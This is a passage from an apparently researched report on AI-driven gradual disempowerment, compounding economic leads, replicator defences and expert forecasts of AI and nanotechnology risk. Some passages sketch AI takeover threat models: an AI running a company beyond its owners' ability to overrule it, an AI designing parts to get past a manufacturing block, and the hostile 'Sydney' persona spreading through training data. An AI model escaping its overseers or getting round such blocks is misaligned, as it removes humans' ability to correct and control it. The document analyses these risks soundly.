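Governments have relied on their citizens for taxes and soldiers, and companies have relied on them for work. This gave people some influence even where they had no vote, because workers could strike and soldiers could refuse to shoot. Binder argues that full automation would end this dependence, since machines would do the work, bring in the revenue and fight the wars. Every government could then be in the position he compares to that of countries that live on oil, where rulers can ignore their people, and often do, because their money comes from oil.

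The comparison with oil states is partly encouraging. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates give their citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs, but little say in how they are ruled. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the revenue in a fund for the whole population. So a government that does not need its citizens' taxes may still treat them well, especially if they controlled it before the money arrived.

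But even oil states need human police, soldiers and officials. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought point out that every dictator has depended on supporters who could change sides. A dictator with an automated army and civil service would no longer depend on such supporters. The regime could also keep its AI systems loyal indefinitely by copying their values unchanged from one generation to the next.

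Pensioners are a more hopeful case. In rich democracies most of them neither work nor fight, yet they receive a large share of public spending, partly because they vote. People can therefore keep their legal rights after they stop being economically useful. But the officials and judges who uphold pensioners' rights have parents, and they expect to grow old themselves. Machines would have no such reason to uphold people's rights unless someone gave them one.

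### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this loss of influence might spread through society. It argues that people keep large institutions working in their interest partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because the institutions depend on human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. AI could weaken both kinds of influence even if its abilities never jump suddenly and no AI system plots to take power.

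Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Most production is therefore done by people and for people. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that let AI systems make decisions to beat rivals that wait for human approval. Investors will favour such companies, because a company can copy an AI worker but needs years to train a human one. People will also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes that takeover more likely. As households earn less, they buy less, and more of the economy produces things for machines.

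Workers might get little warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

Cultural ideas have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so an idea that badly harmed its believers tended to die out with them. If AI systems create ideas and pass them to one another, a harmful idea could survive without human believers. An early example, which did little harm, is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

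Governments would tax AI companies instead of wages, and could use AI surveillance to stop protests before they began. AI systems might draft and interpret laws too complicated for anyone to understand without help. People could still vote, but the politicians they elected would ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the existing law was.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing one institution, such as the economy, can put more strain on another, such as the government. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody has to go hungry, but people then rely entirely on a government that no longer needs them.

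They distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people live comfortably, perhaps better than anyone does now, while their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards nothing, from "absolute disempowerment", in which people can no longer afford necessities. Relative disempowerment follows fairly directly from the loss of bargaining power, but absolute disempowerment also requires machines to compete with people for the things that keep them alive. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) considers an outcome in which AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad possibility, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

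### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in such accounts hardly react. In the model of Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes the problem worse. Real people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank does fail. Fear of AI could similarly cause mass movements and political conflict well before AI systems can replace everyone. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

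Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and organise. They answered that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But tobacco companies lost many of those fights, and governments in much of the world now tax cigarettes heavily and restrict where people can smoke.

Resistance should work best early on, while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. But if wages rise at first, people will have the least reason to resist when they have the most power to do so. Better measurements might help, and Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major company decisions AI systems make, and how much popular content humans still create. Even a strong reaction might not protect people's influence, since a government that feared unrest might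 automate its police sooner.

### How a lead compounds

Whole countries could lose their influence too. Suppose two economies of equal size grow at the same rate, but one starts earlier. The table shows how many times larger the leader is when the other begins to grow.

| Doubling time | Three-month head start | Six-month head start | Two-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 |
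| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 17 million |

If economies double every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times its rival's output. If they double every month, the same head start is 24 doublings, or about 17 million times the output. No national economy could grow that much on Earth, because a world economy that doubled every month would run out of land for solar panels in less than nine months. A rival could then catch up, unless the leader had already taken the land.

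In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examined when a lead would give one country control over the rest, and whether a country could gain such a lead by economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage".

If every economy grows by the same percentage a year, their relative sizes never change. If larger economies grow faster, as they might when output can be turned into more AI workers and robots, the gap widens. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

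Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. With k = 0.1, a country that starts at 1 reaches 10 after nine years. A country that starts at 0.5 reaches only 0.9, so a twofold lead has become elevenfold.

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves, they would form the larger economy and pull ahead. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar gain would give the United States alone about 70 per cent.

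Davidson thinks the most serious obstacle to one country outgrowing the others is that they would copy its technology. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services wherever there are factories, so their AI systems would, for example, show German workers how to build robots in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales and guard every new invention. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could do it, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips.

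A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected leaks to become rare once AI systems do the research, because no human employee would know the secrets. Even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Rivals who can see this coming, some of whom have nuclear weapons, are unlikely to hold back. They could also buy one of the country's robots and take it apart.

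A smaller lead might be enough for military dominance. Davidson and MacAskill have discussed on Forethought's podcast whether having twice a rival's output could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, which is about how long economies have recently taken to double. But a larger economy has that advantage only if its extra output comes from better technology. American output is eight times Britain's, or three doublings, yet British weapons are not 90 years behind American ones.

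Davidson also considered a company that monopolises the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of machinery and buildings, and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If its capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of such capital in the rest of the world. Davidson expected capital to double yearly soon after human-level AI. At that rate, the same growth would take nine years, and governments would have time to step in. He later judged the faster scenario more plausible if an explosion in AI software came first. If an AI system ran such a company and the owners could no longer check or overrule its decisions, the AI itself would hold the lead.

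### Owners, laws and loyal machines

People would not need wages if they owned the machines. If someone had $10,000 in shares that kept pace with the economy, those shares would be worth about $10 million after the economy doubled ten times. But most people own few or no shares, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that ownership is much more unequal than income. Governments could give everyone shares while voters still had the power to demand them.

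Owning property helps people only if the law protects it. Hanson has argued that machines which trade with one another would want secure property rights, and that robbing humans would undermine the system they all relied on. This would give even selfish machines a reason to leave human pensioners alone. But a legal system can protect some owners while allowing others to be robbed. American courts enforced contracts between settlers for generations while settlers and governments took Native American land. Hanson's argument is most convincing if humans and machines hold the same kinds of property under the same rules, because human property would then be hard to single out.

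AI systems that faithfully act for people would be a further safeguard. Everyone could have an adviser that understood any law and could negotiate with any company, so complicated institutions would no longer shut people out. Kulveit and colleagues don't think this is enough. An AI system that does exactly what a company's owners ask will still help the company replace its workers and lobby against regulation. Every system could follow its instructions while society moved away from what people want. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this. Their argument is weaker if the advisers help millions of people notice the problem and agree on a remedy. However, AI systems loyal only to a few owners or officials would leave everybody else worse off.

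### Enough to share

The gains could be so large that those who controlled them could share them while giving up very little. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman calculated that capturing 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth would provide about a million watts per person. If machines became as efficient as human brains and bodies, that power could run 50,000 AI workers or 10,000 human-sized robots per person. If people received only 1 per cent of it, each would still have 10,000 watts, more than four times today's average use.

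Competition would not rule out this much generosity. If two economies started at the same size and only one diverted 1 per cent of its investment to supporting people, it would be only about 7 per cent smaller than its rival after the rival had doubled ten times.

Drexler has used such numbers to argue for cooperation. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he described futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off. When there is little to gain overall, each side does best by taking from the other, but when there is a vast amount to gain, a safe share is worth more than a gamble on having everything.

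Suppose two powers each control half of the world's output, each values every doubling of its wealth equally, and output then grows about a thousandfold. Each gains ten doublings if they split the output evenly, while a power that takes everything gains eleven. If the loser of a fight ends up with only what it has now, fighting makes sense only for a power that is more than 91 per cent sure of winning. If output had merely doubled, a better than even chance would have been enough.

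The argument fails for any party that values the second half of the world as much as the first, such as an AI system whose goal was to have as many computers as possible, or a government that cared only about being stronger than its rival. The two powers might also share everything with each other and leave out everyone who had nothing to bargain with, even though including them would take little from either power. Each side also has to trust the other to keep the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help with this, for instance by building verifiable limits into both sides' automated armies.

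### When trade is not enough to live on

Economists have another reason to expect a role for people. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still employ him, because typing takes time she could spend on legal work. Machines that outperform people at every task might similarly pay people to do some of them.

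Ricardo's result means that each side does better with trade than without it, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to survive. Horses could still pull carts after the lorry was invented, but their work was soon worth less than the cost of feeding and stabling them.

The same could happen to people if machines bid up the price of land, as Moravec expected. The world has about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person, which supplies roughly 100 watts of food energy. Binder's solar panels would generate about 76,000 watts on the same area, enough to run 3,800 AI workers if each used 20 watts, as a human brain does. Once such workers existed, the rent on that land would reflect what they could earn, and hardly any human could earn enough to pay it.

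Someone who owned the field could live on it, or rent it out and buy food elsewhere. People's survival would therefore depend much more on what they owned than on what they could do. They would also need things that nobody owns, such as a climate cool enough to live in. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so an industry that could move into space would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet to humans. The dangerous period would come before industry could move, while people and machines still needed the same land.

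### Successors

Even a civilisation that outgrew humanity and flourished might contain nothing that humans value. Bostrom (2004) argued in *The future of human evolution* that unguided competition could keep creating complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. Humans enjoy music, play and love partly because these helped their ancestors survive and have children. A software mind might gain no such advantage from them.

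Competition among software minds could also work much faster than natural selection. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) considers uploads, human minds copied into computers. Copying an upload might take minutes or hours, so an employer could run millions of whichever version did the most work for the least energy. If conscious experience used computing power without improving the work, versions without it would spread. That could not happen if skilled thinking always brings experience with it, but nobody knows whether it does. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pictured the worst case as a brilliant civilisation with no conscious beings in it.

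Successors that did have feelings could still lead terrible lives. In a passage from the same book, reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom asked whether a typical copied mind would suffer or enjoy working hard. He warned readers not to answer by imagining how they would feel if they worked constantly and never saw their families. An employer might select minds that love their work, or frightened ones if fear made them more productive.

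Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed which kinds of mind succeed. Such a policy would require an authority that no competitor could escape, and that authority might be as dangerous as the competition.

Moravec welcomed the prospect of intelligent machines succeeding humans. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described them as humanity's offspring, since people would build them and pass on their culture to them. Parents do not expect to live forever or to decide what their children become. Moravec thought the machines could remember almost everything about humans and would benefit from doing so. People might even join them by moving their minds into computers. His view is a serious challenge to the belief that the future must belong to *Homo sapiens*, because most of what people admire in one another, such as curiosity and kindness,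 does not obviously depend on having a human body.

But parents accept that their children will replace them partly because they expect the children to be happy and to love some of the same things. Children inherit the capacity for happiness without anybody having to design it. Machines would have only the capacities that their makers or competition had given them, and the robot market Moravec described would reward efficiency whether or not anyone enjoyed it. Parents also usually die of old age, whereas humans might die because machines had raised rents beyond what they could afford.

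### Defences against replicators

People who kept a share of the wealth would still have to protect it, including from self-copying weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an engineered replicator might have no natural predators or diseases to keep it in check. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed "active shields", networks of tiny machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells attack germs. The immune system is evidence that such a defence can work, since it can often defeat a virus it has never encountered.

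A shield would have to be ready before an attack and able to distinguish hostile machines from living things and useful products. Joy objected that a shield could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living world. Whoever controlled the shield would also have machines almost everywhere and could turn them against people.

Phoenix and Drexler proposed a simpler precaution in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004). Molecular factories do not need to contain anything that could survive in the wild. A desktop factory could stay in one place, use purified chemicals that do not occur in nature and take its instructions from an outside computer. It could copy itself only if somebody supplied the designs for all its parts, and its makers could block those designs. This would nearly rule out accidents, but a capable AI system or a determined attacker could still design the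 missing parts and remove the block.

That leaves monitoring. Freitas wanted satellites to watch constantly for the heat of spreading replicators, but a few grams would give off too little heat to detect from space. To find them earlier, inspectors would need to check laboratories, factory sales and perhaps the designs on people's computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that surveillance that could catch a terrorist could also help a government identify dissenters, and a government that no longer needed its citizens would have less reason to hold back. International inspections, like those for nuclear material, would make such abuse harder if no country had already outgrown the others.

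## What experts and forecasters expect

Laboratory results, models and industrial data have not settled most of the five assumptions, so anyone making a decision now must rely partly on informed guesses. Pollsters have usually asked about AI and nanotechnology separately.

### Nanotechnology and AI in one poll

In July 2008, people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes gave their best guesses of the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers, some of which appear below.

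| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Any cause | — | — | 19% |

Survey respondents ranked molecular weapons and AI as the joint most likely causes of extinction. They thought an AI that killed a million people would have about an even chance of killing everyone, but they expected most disasters with molecular weapons to leave survivors. They considered extinction from a nanotechnology accident a tenth as likely as extinction from molecular weapons.

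The respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, where the speakers included Yudkowsky and the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix. Sandberg and Bostrom did not say how many people answered, and they advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. The survey also gave no separate figure for the combined scenario. Someone who expected an AI to kill everyone with molecular weapons could have counted that under either heading or both.

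### Five people on molecular manufacturing

For its 2015 review, Open Philanthropy relied mainly on conversations with Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone. They generally thought some form of molecular manufacturing was plausible in principle, though Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Jones thought molecular manufacturing was unlikely to outperform living things at their own tasks.

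They disagreed more about timing. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a copy of the review with notes on the conversations, gives their estimates. Drexler thought it would be hard to rule out success within ten years of starting a well-funded, well-organised programme. Phoenix thought a secret government project might need as little as ten years. Moriarty guessed that, with luck, researchers might build tiny three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, and that anything advanced was extremely unlikely before then. Marblestone considered serious danger extremely unlikely within ten years.

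These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because Drexler's ten years would start only once the programme was funded, while Moriarty was predicting what would actually happen.

The interviewees also disagreed about whether a project could be kept secret. Phoenix argued that a government could hire competent but little-known chemists and physicists, so nobody would notice when they stopped publishing. Marblestone replied that gaps in chemical shipments, funding and researchers' time would reveal the project. He added that secret projects miss lucky discoveries made elsewhere, such as DNA origami. CBN worked for years without publishing in scientific journals, which gives Phoenix's argument some support, although CBN's patents were public.

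Five people are a very small sample, and two were leading advocates of the technology. Nick Beckstead, who prepared the review, had worked with Drexler. Other scientists were harsher. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering wrote that most scientists believed a self-copying mechanical nanorobot was impossible, though Open Philanthropy doubted that this criticism applied to Drexler's later factories. In 2006 the National Research Council declined to take a position. All these judgements are more than ten years old and mostly concern how fast human researchers would progress.

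### Researchers on Good's argument

Far more people have given an opinion on the intelligence explosion. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Some of the researchers were shown a modern version of Good's argument: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

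The researchers rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". The median answer was "even chance" (41 to 60 per cent), the same as in 2016 and 2022.

The word "could" makes the argument easier to accept, because someone can believe the loop might cause a tenfold speed-up without expecting it to. Grace and colleagues also asked what would follow once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answers were much lower for the near term.

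| What would happen | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than people in every profession | 10% | 60% |

The typical researcher therefore thought a large acceleration was likely in the long run but a sudden one was unlikely. These answers predate the coding agents that now do much of the work at AI companies. The newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, reports answers from 2024, and its full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

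Later evidence comes from smaller or less representative groups. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews from August and September 2025, found that the views of people at leading companies differed from those of people at universities. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow it deliberately.

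Such employees see unpublished results, so their warning deserves attention. But the signatures don't show how many colleagues declined to sign, and "a real risk" could mean a 2 per cent chance or a 50 per cent chance. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could favour this without expecting an intelligence explosion.

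### The chance of extinction

Grace and colleagues also asked 1,321 of their respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. The question covers both extinction and a permanent loss of human influence, and it does not mention nanotechnology or any other method.

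Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed the result. Frightened people may be more likely to reply to such surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answered that the invitations had not mentioned risk and that 15 per cent of those invited had taken part, a normal rate for a survey of this size. The median was also 5 per cent among researchers who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that a few activists did not produce the result, but it also suggests that many of the answers were quick guesses.

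Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a very similar question, put to an audience at Harvard University before a talk on the subject. Part of the gap may reflect different wording and two more years of AI progress, but people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already.

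Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and concluded that the existential threat was not what concerned most of them (Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). This is compatible with a median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of extinction, because someone who holds that estimate may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The London survey had a response rate of only 4 per cent, according to Grace.

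### What a question measures

Researchers can give very different answers to questions that look almost the same. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the corresponding date for every *occupation* was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close together. Some respondents named the year when a probability would be reached, and others gave a probability for a fixed year. For the question about tasks, this difference in format changed the forecast wait from 17 years to 34.

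In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported its expert panel's average estimate as a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI compressing years of research into days or weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events.

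Someone might answer 23 per cent because they see a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress and expect the whole panel to recognise it if it happens, or because they are sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. The figure is therefore poor evidence about the probability of an intelligence explosion.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050. The forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which requires an intelligence explosion or nanotechnology.

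### Multiplying five guesses

A forecaster can estimate the chance of the whole scenario by multiplying the chances of its five assumptions, each judged as if the earlier ones had come true. If each assumption has a 50 per cent chance, the scenario has about a 3 per cent chance. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the result is about 33 per cent, roughly ten times higher, though few people could say with confidence which of the two figures better describes their view of a given assumption.

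The phrase "given that the earlier steps have happened" is easy to forget, and leaving it out can make the result far too low. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes extraordinarily good at science and strategy. If it does, each step has a 90 per cent chance, and if not, each has 10 per cent. Someone who considers any one step alone will correctly give it 50 per cent, and multiplying five such answers gives 3 per cent. The true figure is

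0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 = 0.295

or about 30 per cent. The steps tend to succeed or fail together because they share a cause. Once one has happened, AI is probably extraordinary, so the chances of the next four rise to about 82, 89, 90 and 90 per cent.

Forecasters expect a shared cause of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters considered a global AI catastrophe about five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. The second assumption is partly an exception, because intelligence cannot change what physics allows.

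Forecasters can avoid the mistake by giving conditional estimates directly. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot with the institute. Eight experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) estimated future acceleration under several hypothetical conditions. The group was too small to show what experts in general believe, but its answers can show where people disagree.

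A low figure for the full chain also says little about the chance of being left behind, because other routes lead to the same outcome. Suppose again that each assumption has an independent 50 per cent chance. Add a 50 per cent chance, also independent, that ordinary robots would outgrow human industry without any molecular machines. Whichever machines win, people lose their place only if the fifth assumption holds, so the chance is

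0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.5^4)) = 0.27

Someone who then learned that molecular manufacturing was impossible would lower this estimate only to 25 per cent. With these made-up figures, nanotechnology greatly affects how fast people might be left behind but barely affects whether they are.

Participants at the Oxford conference appear to have combined the separate risks fairly sensibly. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction from eight separate causes add up to 17.6 per cent, and their median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19 per cent. The two figures need not match exactly, because group medians don't have to add up and some causes overlap, as "all wars" includes nuclear wars.

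### How earlier forecasts turned out

Advocates of nanotechnology have repeatedly expected it too soon. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, called a molecular fabricator plausible within a decade and "maybe even sooner". Jones wrote in 2004 that this was highly implausible, and he was right. The nanotechnology catastrophe Yudkowsky predicted had not happened by 2015, and Freitas and Merkle had not completed their three stages by 2023. Marblestone was also right in 2014 to expect no serious danger for ten years. Drexler's forecast is harder to judge because nobody has started exactly the programme he described, though CBN's programme has lasted almost as long.

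The record of AI forecasts is more complicated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a pattern in which forecasters place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they are asked. The evidence for this is limited. The 2023 survey fits, with a forecast of 24 years, but the 2016 and 2022 surveys gave much longer forecasts.

More recently, experts have often expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for machines that can do every task became 13 years earlier. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI would score 33 per cent on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the problems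 soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

People who volunteered forecasts for 2025 were about right on AI test scores, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their median date for AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy over one year gives that date some support, but it is much easier to predict next year's test scores than when AI will reach that level.

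If past forecasts are any guide, AI is likely to advance sooner than most experts say, and molecular manufacturing is likely to arrive later than its advocates say. That would leave a longer period in which AI is very capable but has to rely on ordinary factories. However, the failed nanotechnology forecasts were mostly about human researchers, and nobody has a track record of predicting what AI systems can achieve in a chemistry laboratory.
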